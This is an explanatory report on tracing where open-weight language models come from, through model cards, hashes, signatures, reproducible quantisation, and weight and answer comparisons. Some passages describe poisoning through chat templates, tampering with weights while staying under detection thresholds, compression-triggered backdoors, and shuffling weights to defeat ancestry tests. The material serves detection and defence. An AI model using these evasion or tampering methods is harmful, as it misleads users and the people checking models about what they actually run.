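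People who tried "DeepSeek-R1" on a laptop and formed a view of its reasoning or refusals were judging a different model, the 8B one, although DeepSeek made that model too and it was not a stranger's altered version. Ollama could fix much of this while keeping the short name. LM Studio, a rival program, also uses the name *deepseek-r1* on its hub, but explains in the page's first sentence that the model is a distilled version built on Qwen3 8B.

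Small losses of detail add up as a model is repeatedly repackaged. If each person who repackages it has an 80% chance of passing on a given detail, such as the parent's version, the chance that the detail survives four repackagings is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. People who make later copies rarely restore a lost detail, because most rely on the description that came with the copy they started from.

### Account names and takedowns

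Hub operators can remove mislabelled models. Hugging Face's terms forbid misleading content, and the company may delete anything it has a concern about, at its discretion. Anyone who opens an account for an organisation declares that they have the authority to do so. The terms also forbid users from removing the reference to a customary licence. This rule would cover many of the lost licence labels found in the audits of model supply chains.

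An account's claim to represent an organisation doesn't prove that it does. In May 2025, Kastner asked other Debian developers whether the "debian" account on Hugging Face was theirs (*Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, 2025). He also contacted the hub and opened a temporary account called "DebianOrg". As he understood the process, people with a debian.org email address would eventually join the verified organisation automatically. He could not join "debian", so he concluded that its owner had never linked it to Debian's domain. He still had more steps to take before Debian could claim the name.

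This kind of verification shows that an account's owner controls an email domain. It would expose "EleuterAI", the misspelled account behind PoisonGPT, as an impostor to anyone who looked for the mark. It does not guarantee that the owner's model cards are accurate.

The software site GitHub has a more explicit rule banning usernames and organisation names that are similar enough to mislead people. GitHub also refuses to hand over a username just because the account looks inactive, and considers such requests only as part of a trademark complaint. Hugging Face can reach the same result under its rules on deceptive content, which it used to take down PoisonGPT, but if it published a rule about similar names, developers would know in advance what they could complain about.

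The hub has enforced its rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder justified one removal partly by saying that impersonating people without consent broke the terms of use, yet similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes other prohibited material on the site, including models for making sexual images of celebrities.

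Heron's developer could report the repository, as any user can. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, a report opens a public discussion. Other visitors can then see the warning before the hub has decided anything. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face favours settling conflicts between users and uploaders collaboratively. That suits a hobbyist who forgot to rename a model, but it is too slow for malware that reaches the top of the trending list within a day.

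The formal route is a takedown notice. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from a service that monitors website terms, quotes Hugging Face's procedure from the policy version dated April 2025, which was still in force in October 2026. Anyone who believes that content infringes their intellectual property can send a notice. If the uploader files a valid counter-notice, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action. The developer would have a stronger copyright claim over a copied card than over altered weights, which copyright may not protect. Ollama's *Terms of Service* also provide for the removal of material that infringes copyright, but a complaint about a name does not fit well under copyright.

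Hugging Face keeps a public repository of the takedown notices it receives. This discourages abuse a little, because the public could see if Heron's developer tried to remove models truthfully labelled "based on Heron-8B".

Removing a model from one hub leaves copies elsewhere. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users reuploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A renamed copy would be even harder to find. Hugging Face's malware scans, which the Australian regulator eSafety mentions in *Hugging Face*, look for malicious code and would not reveal a false name or that a model no longer refuses harmful requests.

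### A card for an altered Heron

The hobbyist who fine-tuned Heron-8B on a medical forum could have prevented most of the confusion with a short model card. The details in this example are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | ForumMed-8B, version 1.0. Heron's developer did not make or approve this model. |
| Parent | Heron-8B, revision 4f1c9e7 |
| SHA-256 hash of the parent's weights | 9b1e…c04a (shortened) |
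| Method | LoRA, rank 16, on 40,000 question-and-answer pairs from a medical forum (10 million tokens). Correction then added to the weights. |
| Intended changes | Answers questions about symptoms at once. Heron asks for details first. No change to refusals intended. |
| Tests rerun | 200 harmful requests: Heron refused 192, ForumMed 171. 100 descriptions of medical emergencies: Heron advised urgent care for 96, ForumMed for 88. |
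| Tests not rerun | Bias, drug interactions, and prompts designed to get around refusals. Heron's results for these do not apply to ForumMed. |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight gives a different code, so anyone with a copy of Heron can check whether it is the version the hobbyist says they started from. The hash doesn't prove that ForumMed descends from that file, because anyone could copy the code from Heron's page. Signed records can show who vouched for a file, but the description they vouched for could still be false.

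The entry for intended changes lets readers compare what the hobbyist intended with what happened. The hobbyist meant to leave refusals unchanged, but ForumMed refused 21 fewer harmful requests than Heron. A clinic that read the card would learn this before using the model. If the hobbyist had copied Heron's card instead, the clinic would have seen 192 refusals out of 200 and relied on ForumMed to refuse that often.

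A safety result applies only to the tested weights. Copying Heron's score to a derivative's model card assumes that the changes made to Heron did not affect the score. Han and Takahashi's tests of public derivatives showed that such changes can raise or lower scores substantially. Hidden instructions and filters can shift results too, so the card should also record the settings used in the tests.

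The fine-tuner can still cite Heron's test results as background, clearly marked as Heron's. The volunteer who compresses ForumMed can cite ForumMed's results in the same way. Rerunning the tests on the new model is better, but a hobbyist may have neither the prompts nor the money. Heron's developer could help by publishing a small set of test prompts and a grading program with the weights, though some people would then train their models to pass those tests.

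### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

A model card is reliable only if the person who wrote it is honest. An impostor can fill one in as easily as anyone else, and the thieves behind the fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's card. Copying a card also becomes more useful to impostors as people trust cards more.

But many omissions seem to have ordinary causes. Roughly two thirds of the producers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while only about one in eight said the same of competition. Someone hiding a model's origin would be unlikely to admit it in a survey, but the answers fit how uploaders responded to two requests for the missing information. In 2024 julien-c, a member of Hugging Face's staff, suggested adding the base model to a compressed copy's card in a request titled *Also specify base_model here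 to display in the hub UI*. The uploader made the change and promised to include the field from then on. Another staff member, davanstrien, proposed the same addition to a different model in *Add base_model metadata*, and its uploader accepted it.

Uploaders may also write a good card for the credit it brings. In *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026), 19 people who make and share image models described using attribution tools to protect themselves and build a reputation. But a card written for self-promotion may well describe the maker's improvements in more detail than the safeguards they weakened.

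Hubs could make honest disclosure easier by requiring every uploader to name a parent model or choose "none" or "unknown", and by suggesting an answer from the configuration file. Consumers in the survey favoured mandatory templates and disclosure of parent models. An answer of "unknown" is more useful than a blank because readers learn that the uploader doesn't know either. A hub could also warn an uploader whose card closely matches one from another account. Compressed copies would trigger many of these warnings for innocent reasons, but a warning would have given the hobbyist a chance to correct the copied safety results.

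Such a rule would also help a little against liars. Uploaders can leave the parent field blank today without breaking any rule, but writing "none" on a derivative of Heron would be a misleading statement, which Hugging Face forbids. Heron's developer would need evidence from the model itself to prove the statement false.

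## Is this file the original, a faithful conversion or an altered model?

If the developer has published a hash or a signature, anyone with a model file can check within minutes whether it is an exact copy of the release. But many people run compressed copies, which fail the check whether or not anyone has tampered with them. To tell a faithful conversion from an altered derivative, the user has to repeat the conversion or compare the copy with the original, which takes much more work.

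### One short code for 16 gigabytes

The model card for ForumMed included a SHA-256 hash of Heron's weights. A program calculates this hash from the whole file, and the result is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters. Identical files always have the same hash. If a file is a near-copy, about half of the bits in its hash differ from the original's. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same one.

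Comparing a copy's hash with the developer's is only as reliable as the user's source for the developer's hash. Someone who uploads a fake Heron can post the fake's hash beside it, and every download will match. According to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, the hub identifies large files by their SHA-256 hash. This hash helps catch a damaged download, but it matches whatever file the uploader supplied, genuine or fake.

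### Signing a list of files

A digital signature ties the hash to the developer. The developer creates a private key, which they keep secret, and a matching public key, which they publish. They sign the hash with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The scheme relies on signatures being infeasible to forge without the private key. A user who has the right public key can check a download from any site, including one they don't trust.

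A release usually contains many files, such as the weights (often in several parts), the configuration, the tokenizer and the model card. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing these files from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program hashes every file, writes the names and hashes in a list and signs the list. It saves the signature separately, so the release doesn't change. To check a copy, the user's program verifies the signature on the list, hashes the copy's files and compares the hashes with those in the list.

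The list should cover everything that affects how the model runs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because people often sign only the weights or the packaged program, leaving templates and settings files open to change. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack. The five malicious models that Düzgün found also worked through their chat templates, so signing only the weights would offer little protection against them.

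### How a public log ties a signature to a publisher

Developers can lose private keys or have them stolen, and users may struggle to find the right public key. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the process for models:

1. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated training process can log in under its own identity.
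2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new public key to that identity. It is valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The developer's program signs the list of hashes.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log.
5. The user's program checks the signature, the identity and a proof that the log contains the entry.

The log shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid, so the signature remains useful after the certificate expires. It also lets developers look for signatures they didn't make. If a thief took over the Heron developer's login and signed an altered model, the signature would pass the check, but the developer could find it in the log and warn people. Someone has to monitor the log for this to work, because it doesn't distinguish false signatures from real ones.

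Users can check that the log contains an entry without downloading the whole log. The log hashes its entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 intermediate hashes. Removing or changing an old entry would change the final hash. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026), which uses the same kind of log for other software, therefore assumes that enough outsiders monitor the log to notice this.

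### Who signs models

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the foundation's signing tool in April 2025. The tool signs a model with one command and checks it with another. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still labels the software "Alpha".

To check a Sigstore signature, the user has to enter the identity they expect, because otherwise the check shows only that somebody signed the files. For the Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* gives that identity as an IBM email address and the company's own login service. IBM signs every set of Granite 4.0 weights on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, but calls signing an experimental feature.

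NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, including other companies' models. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which users check against NVIDIA's certificate. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the copy matches Meta's release. The copy's version label, "bf16-tool-calling-fix", suggests that someone made a correction. To confirm that they have Meta's exact files, users would need a hash or signature from Meta.

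Google's model hub Kaggle has tried signing models automatically on upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. Under such a system, the makers of PoisonGPT would have received a valid signature for "EleuterAI", and users would still have had to notice that the name was not "EleutherAI". OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) is therefore too optimistic when it says that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account.

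### Fetch a fixed version, not a name

Downloading a model by name alone is unsafe because the file under that name can change if the model is updated or someone takes over an abandoned account. Saraf and Balassiano recommend also specifying a commit identifier, which refers to one saved state of the repository.

The commit identifier is a hash that depends on the files and their history. A stranger who reopens the account of Heron's developer can reuse the name but can't in practice upload different files under the old identifier. A program that requests the old commit would get an error instead of the stranger's model.

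Version labels are less safe because the account's owner can move them to other files. Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for security mistakes, warns about unpinned downloads from Hugging Face. Its *B615* documentation lists requests for "main" and "v1.0.0" among the unsafe examples.

In *LLM Code Smells* (2026), Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues scanned 692 open-source projects that use language models and found calls without a fixed version in 381 (55%). When they checked a sample of the scan's warnings by hand, about 13% were wrong. The count also includes calls to hosted models, where the provider controls the version, so it doesn't show how many downloads from hubs lack a fixed version.

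Pinning doesn't make the first download trustworthy. A clinic that pins the volunteer's mislabelled "Heron-8B-Q4" will receive that same file every time. Pinning a genuine release also means missing later corrections until someone changes the identifier. For sensitive uses, Saraf and Balassiano also suggest scanning the model and keeping a copy in storage the user controls.

### Why honest conversions fail the check

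A four-bit version of Heron can't have the same hash as the sixteen-bit original. A harmless change of precision and a single malicious edit both change the hash, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. Even two honest people who compress the same weights with the same program can get different files.

The common four-bit GGUF formats divide the weights into small blocks and store a scale for each block and a whole number from 0 to 15 for each weight. In simplified form, the compressed weight is the scale times the number. With a scale of 0.0100, a weight of 0.073 is stored as 7, which gives a compressed weight of 0.0700. The conversion program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error.

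When two scales are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference determines which one the program picks. Some builds round once when they calculate a × b + c, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. An Apple computer and an ordinary PC can therefore produce different scales for the same block.

### Repeating the conversion

If the user knows every input and setting, they can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether publishers provide enough information for this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. For the other 198, they looked for the full-precision weights, the version and build settings of the conversion program, and any calibration file. A calibration file contains statistics from running the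 model on sample text, which help the program decide which weights to preserve most accurately.

Liu and Tsai could obtain the weights and any calibration file for at most 148 repositories. Only 19 model cards named the version of the conversion program, and none fully described how the publisher had built the program.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from the account bartowski, which documents its conversions better than most. The table shows what share of the tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model) in each four-bit file they reproduced exactly on a PC. The "recipe" lists the tensors that the publisher stored at higher precision.

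| Model | Tensors in the file | Identical, using the model card alone | Identical, with the recipe added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Granite-4.2-3b | 363 | 263 | 363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 170 | No change (standard recipe) |

A user can read the recipe from the compressed file, although the card omits it. On an Apple computer, the three Qwen3.5 files matched only after Liu and Tsai also turned off single-step arithmetic. The Qwen2.5-7B file came from an older version of the program, whose results also depended on the type of processor. Liu and Tsai never found the right combination for that file.

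Turning off single-step arithmetic by default would remove much of this trouble with almost no loss of quality. In a test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, it changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error. A volunteer proposed the change to llama.cpp, the project behind the conversion program, but the project had not adopted it by September 2026.

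Calibration files are harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text and the same model, and none of its 186 entries matched the original. Using their version in the conversion changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to supply the original calibration file, not just explain how they made it.

A matching rebuild settles which model a file was made from. Suppose a clinic has the volunteer's "Heron-8B-Q4" and tries to rebuild it from the developer's weights. The result doesn't match, but the clinic can't tell whether it used the wrong settings or the wrong parent model. If it then rebuilds the file from the hobbyist's medical model and gets the same bytes, it knows that the volunteer started from that model. To try this, the clinic would first have to suspect the hobbyist's model and find a copy.

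### A signed record of how someone made the file

The volunteer's signature on the four-bit file would show only who made it. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a record of the inputs: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the program's settings, and parts such as the tokenizer and chat template. Other people could then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log, so the clinic would only have to read them. If the record allows only one possible output, one honest person who repeats the conversion can expose a false record.

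Ordinary software already has a framework for such records, called SLSA. Its records cover who built a program, the instructions and settings they used, and the hashes of the components, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The format could also hold the details of a model conversion, but none of the model-signing and record-keeping standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file or a usable description of the build settings.

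A bill of materials lists what a product contains. For a derivative, it could name the parent model, the training data, the licences and the software. If someone discovers a fault in Heron, the list helps a company find every product that contains it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the list doesn't show which hub supplied the file. The list also doesn't prove that the parent it names is the real one.

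Missing information is the main obstacle for models. Ajibode and colleagues argue that standards for AI bills of materials will remain theoretical until someone can reliably fill in the missing entries on hubs. Signing an entry predicted by their classifiers wouldn't make it more accurate.

Fine-tuning is harder to repeat than conversion. To rebuild ForumMed, someone would need the forum posts, every training setting and probably very similar hardware, because graphics processors can add numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. Attested training avoids the need to repeat the work, because a protected part of the computer's hardware signs a statement about which program ran on which inputs. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that combines such hardware with public logs to record a model's history from training to deployment, and reports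 trying it on two example pipelines.

For ForumMed, such a record could show that a particular program trained the exact Heron release on a file with a particular hash, without making the posts public. It wouldn't show whether the posts contained good medical advice. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is still no efficient way to bind attestations about training data to the models derived from it.

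### Comparing the weights

If nobody can repeat the work, the user can compare the suspect model with the original. For two full-precision files of the same shape, the simplest method is to subtract one set of weights from the other:

D = W′ − W

Subtracting the original weights from those of an exact copy gives zeros everywhere. A LoRA adapter added to the weights leaves a regular pattern. If its rank is 16, for example, all the differences in a layer are combinations of 16 rows of numbers, apart from rounding. Ordinary rounding errors have no such pattern. The user can also see from the differences which layers changed, but not what the model learned.

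Subtracting a four-bit file's weights from those of its sixteen-bit original works poorly, because rounding has changed almost every weight. It is better to convert the original to the same format, then compare the two compressed files. Liu and Tsai measured the difference between two faithful conversions of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that used different build settings. The conversions differed in 0.22% of the weights, and the median change was 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor.

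They then tampered with the model by moving randomly chosen four-bit numbers up or down by one. The median change was about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as large. In the example with the scale, an honest conversion that picks 0.0101 instead of 0.0100 moves the weight from 0.0700 to only 0.0707, but a tamperer who changes the stored 7 to an 8 moves it to 0.0800.

Liu and Tsai counted the large changes and could detect random tampering with as little as 0.02% of the weights when they knew which two build environments they were comparing. When they had to allow for five pairs of environments, the detection limit rose to 0.2%. At that limit, about two million random edits could go undetected in a model of this size.

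A careful attacker can change a model's behavior by altering a small fraction of its weights. Liu and Tsai changed only the weights for a single word and kept every change below their threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A similar edit changed a factual answer, but a third, meant to change the answer to two plus two, failed. None of their statistics detected these edits. A large difference in weights is therefore a good reason to investigate a file, but a small difference doesn't rule out tampering.

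### Comparing the answers

A user who cares about Heron's caution can test it directly. The most sensitive method compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the original's probability for word x, and Q(x) is the suspect's. The divergence is zero if the models agree completely. Suppose that, when someone asks for help with a weapon, Heron begins a refusal with 95% probability and an answer with 5%. The divergence is about 0.001 for a compressed copy that gives 94% and 6%, and about 0.96 for an altered model that gives 30% and 70%.

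Averaging can hide the change. Suppose only ten of 1,000 test prompts ask about weapons, and the altered model's divergence from Heron is about 1 on those ten and 0.001 on the rest. Its average divergence is then about 0.011, and a harmless but cruder compression of Heron could easily have the same average. The user should therefore check the subjects that matter, such as weapons and medical emergencies, separately.

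Counting refusals is easier to understand but needs more prompts. On ForumMed's card, the gap between Heron's 192 refusals out of 200 and ForumMed's 171 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If a compressed copy refused 190, the gap would be only one percentage point, and the user couldn't tell from this test whether the model had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the refusal rate from 96% to 94%, the user would need about 1,900 prompts for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones.

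These tests find only the differences that someone thought to look for. Newer methods search more widely. In one, a third language model reads both models' answers to thousands of varied prompts and proposes a description of how they differ, such as "recommends a drug without asking about symptoms". The user then checks the description on new prompts. Researchers can also compare the internal activity of the two models as they process the same text. Both methods may reveal a change that nobody expected, but they can still miss one that appears only in response to a rare phrase. Comparing internal activity alone can also miss a loss of safety, as Han and Takahashi found.

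### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature identifies a signer, who may be dishonest, and doesn't show that the model has good values. A developer can sign a model that gives dangerous advice, perhaps without knowing that it does. Liu and Tsai discuss a case in which an attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until someone compresses them. The compressed model would misbehave even if the weights had a valid signature, the volunteer converted them honestly, and anyone who repeated the conversion got an exact match. Liu and Tsai got no working attack when they ran published code for this on a small model, but other researchers have demonstrated such attacks. The sensible precaution is to test the compressed version that people will use.

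Finally, a signature check covers only the files that the user has. Customers of the "heron-8b" endpoint have no file to hash, so the company could verify the signed release and then serve them a different model.

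## Can a model's weights or answers prove which model it was derived from?

An investigator who has the weights of two models can often show beyond reasonable doubt that they are related. The models' answers alone are weaker evidence, usually enough to justify further investigation but not an accusation. Neither test can show that a model is the original, because a model altered to give dangerous advice is still related to the model it came from.

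Tests of a model's weights or answers are for cases where nobody has a trustworthy record of where the model came from. Suppose Osprey's makers say they trained it themselves, but Heron-8B's developer suspects they fine-tuned Heron-8B and renamed it. Comparing hashes won't help, because fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer has to look for traces of Heron-8B in Osprey itself.

### What a p-value measures

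The developer could measure how similar the two sets of weights are, but would need to know what scores unrelated models get to judge whether a score is high enough to show a connection. Two models with the same design, trained on much the same text, might have somewhat similar weights even if they share no ancestor.

Researchers can answer that question with a p-value. This is the probability that two models would look at least as similar as the pair being tested if each had started from its own random weights. If the p-value is 0.01, unrelated models would look at least this similar one time in 100.

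Among 1,000 unrelated models, about ten would have a p-value of 0.01 or less by chance. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean there is a 1% chance that Osprey's makers are telling the truth. That probability also depends on how strong the reasons for suspecting them were and how many other models the developer tested first.

### The reordering test

Zhu and colleagues at Stanford found a way to calculate exact p-values without training new models. Their method works because shuffling a layer's hidden units doesn't change the model's answers.

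The order of the units makes no difference during training either. The starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for every position, and the usual training methods update every unit by the same rule. Training was therefore exactly as likely to produce any shuffled copy of Heron as Heron itself.

Fine-tuning leaves the order alone. If Osprey came from Heron, its 17th hidden unit is a slightly changed version of Heron's 17th. If Osprey began from its own random weights, the two units have nothing to do with each other, and the real Heron should resemble Osprey no more than a shuffled Heron does. The test goes as follows:

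1. Score the similarity of Heron's weights to Osprey's, for example by the distance between them.
2. Shuffle Heron's hidden units at random and score the shuffled copy against Osprey.
3. Repeat this until there are T shuffled copies.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the real Heron, and call this number k.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator stands for the real Heron, which is one of T + 1 equally likely orderings. With 99 shuffled copies, p = 1/100 = 0.01 if none scores as high as the real one, and p = 5/100 = 0.05 if four do.

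The result is valid whatever text the two models learned from and however Osprey was trained, but the developer must know that Heron's training treated all hidden units alike. The argument would fail if, for instance, Heron's training gave each unit a different learning rate according to its position.

With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, however obvious the relationship, and reaching one in a million would take about a million copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore also devised a faster version, which pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, units tend to pair with those in the same position, the 17th with the 17th and so on. The pairing between unrelated models is a random shuffle, so the p-value is the probability that a random shuffle would match the original order at least as closely, which a known formula gives directly.

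The faster version produces one p-value per layer and combines them with the standard Fisher's method, so weak evidence from many layers can add up to strong evidence. For example, if each of 32 layers has a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value is less than one in ten million.

### Llama's relatives, and Miqu

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as the seven-billion-weight Llama, whose ancestry they could look up. Of the 210 pairs these models form, 69 are related, and the tests found all 69. In the faster version, the p-values for related pairs were smaller than 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of what the software could represent. Llama 2 and the first Llama, which Meta trained separately, had p-values between 0.25 and 0.98, depending on the version of the test.

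The hardest case was Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 through Code Llama, Meta's programming model. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it was trained on 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training tokens. Others put the number at 700 billion. A model can therefore cross the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers and still be plainly recognisable as a descendant.

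The group also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model. Its p-value against the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 was again too small to represent, while Llama 3.1 and a finance model of the same size had p-values above 0.5. Mistral's chief executive had already acknowledged in 2024 that the company built the model from Llama 2, so the result is a useful check of the test against separate evidence.

### When someone has shuffled the weights

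Osprey's makers could defeat the reordering test by shuffling Osprey's hidden units before releasing it. The model would give the same answers, but its 17th unit would no longer correspond to Heron's 17th, and the p-value would look like that of an unrelated model. A high p-value is therefore no evidence of independence if the makers had a reason to hide the connection.

For such cases, Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, here called the matching test. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. One set computes a value, and the other, the gate, controls how much of that value passes through. Anyone who moves a unit's gate weights to a new position must move its value weights to the same position, or the model stops working properly.

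The investigator runs the same text through both models and pairs up their hidden units twice, once by their gate responses and once by their values. If Osprey is Heron with its hidden units shuffled, both pairings undo the same shuffle, so they agree. If the models are unrelated, both pairings are arbitrary and there is no reason for them to agree.

The test does not give an exact p-value, because nobody can list every way of disguising a model and prove that the test withstands them all. In practice, its results behaved like p-values. They were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs among the 21 models, as p-values should be for unrelated models, and were practically zero for every related pair.

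Zhu and colleagues also checked for false alarms in a harder case by training two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Neither test identified the models as related. To see how much a copyist would have to rebuild to avoid detection, they replaced one of the 32 feed-forward layers in Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, with a layer twice as wide, trained from scratch to do the same job. They repeated this for each layer. The matching test still detected the relationship every time, even when applied to the replaced layer alone.

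The matching test also works on models of different sizes. Meta made the three-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by cutting down the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and the test indicated which layers of the larger model had supplied which layers of the smaller one. It also traced individual units in the first layer, where the smaller model's 8,192 units came from throughout the larger model's 14,336.

However, the tests cannot distinguish a parent model from a sibling. If Osprey and ForumMed both descend from Heron, they will match each other and Heron. The tests are also symmetric, so a match doesn't show which model came first. To establish that, the developer needs dated evidence, such as a public signing log entry for Heron that predates Osprey's appearance.

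### Testing from answers alone

If Osprey's makers never release its weights, the developer can only send prompts and study the answers, as Cursor's customers had to do with Composer 2.

Comparing answers directly is an unreliable way to tell whether one model was derived from another. When Zhu and colleagues measured how much models' next-word probabilities differed, Code Llama was further from its own ancestor, Llama 2, than two unrelated models were. Fine-tuning can greatly change what a model writes, while independently trained models often produce similar answers because they have learned the same language.

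*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the suspected parent with control models, which cannot be ancestors of the suspected derivative. The investigator sends the same random prompts to all of these models and records only the first token of each answer. The prompts have to leave the next word open. "To be or not to" would be useless because almost every model completes it with "be".

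Suppose Osprey gives the same first token as Heron on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the most similar control agrees with Osprey on 410. The gap of 21 percentage points is more than nine times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. If that control agreed on 600, the gap would be less than one standard error and the test would find no significant difference. Heron has to agree with Osprey significantly more often than every control does, and the investigator lowers the p-value thresholds to account for the multiple comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05.

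In two collections totaling over 600 models, 90–95% of the models that the test flagged as derived were actually derived (its precision), and it found 80–90% of all the derived models (its recall). None of the models had more than four billion weights, and nobody was trying to avoid detection.

Poorly chosen controls can suggest a relationship that doesn't exist or hide one that does. If the suspect writes computer code and all the controls are general-purpose models, any other coding model will look like its parent. Two independently developed diagnosis models might also agree with each other because medical questions leave little choice of answer. A control that itself descends from Heron will agree with Osprey about as often as Heron does, which hides the relationship between Heron and Osprey.

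### Prompts that a model can barely decide

Random prompts are inefficient because most of them reveal little. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, a method for designing prompts for one particular model. The investigator starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and a randomly chosen pair of words. A program then searches for text to add to the instruction so that Heron is slightly more likely to output one word of the pair than the other, and rarely outputs anything else.

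Heron favors one word only slightly, so an unrelated model may well favor the other. Models derived from Heron tend to favor the same word. The investigator repeats this for about 300 pairs and counts how often the suspect model's choice matches Heron's. To set the threshold, they run the same prompts on models known to be unrelated. The threshold is those models' average rate of agreement with Heron plus some multiple of the standard deviation. If unrelated models agreed on 55% of the pairs on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, a threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 67%.

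Hu and colleagues tested the method on 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised derivatives of five models. When they could see only the answers, they identified 87–96% of the fine-tuned derivatives, depending on the original model, and 81–98% of the quantised ones. They wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of the unrelated models. An older method, which checks whether the suspect model repeats one particular string, wrongly flagged half of the unrelated models in a comparison on Llama 3.

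The developer has to prepare the prompts only once, which took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. Checking a suspect model took 14 seconds when the service provided the probabilities of the model's words. Without them, the investigator has to send each prompt about 100 times to estimate the probabilities, which took 30,000 requests and 28 minutes.

The fine-tuned derivatives that the method missed mostly performed poorly. For example, the missed descendants of Mistral-7B had lost about a fifth of their performance on general benchmarks. The method therefore works best on the derivatives most worth passing off, since few people would pay for a badly degraded version of Heron.

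A false alarm rate of 1.5% is small when testing one suspect, but it can produce many false accusations in a search across many models. Suppose a hub has 50 hidden descendants of Heron among 10,000 unrelated models. A search with a detection rate of 94% and a false alarm rate of 1.5% would flag 47 of the descendants and 150 unrelated models, so about three quarters of the accusations would be false. The developer should use such a search to choose which models to examine with a stronger test.

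### Models that learned from the same text

A more basic problem with answers is that models can resemble each other because they were trained on the same text. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this effect in *TokenPrint*. They gave 32 models 250 unfinished sentences, mostly about facts, and compared the 20 words that each model ranked as most likely to come next. The score for two lists is the number of words on both, divided by the number of distinct words on either.

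| Relationship | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Models that shared data but no weights scored at least as high as models and their fine-tuned descendants. Part of the difference came from vocabulary, and correcting for it made the scores nearly equal (0.35 and 0.33). The top two categories have only three pairs each, but Wu and colleagues saw the same effect of shared data in models from other organisations. So if Osprey answers like Heron, Osprey's makers can say that both models learned from the same public text, and comparing their answers may not disprove this.

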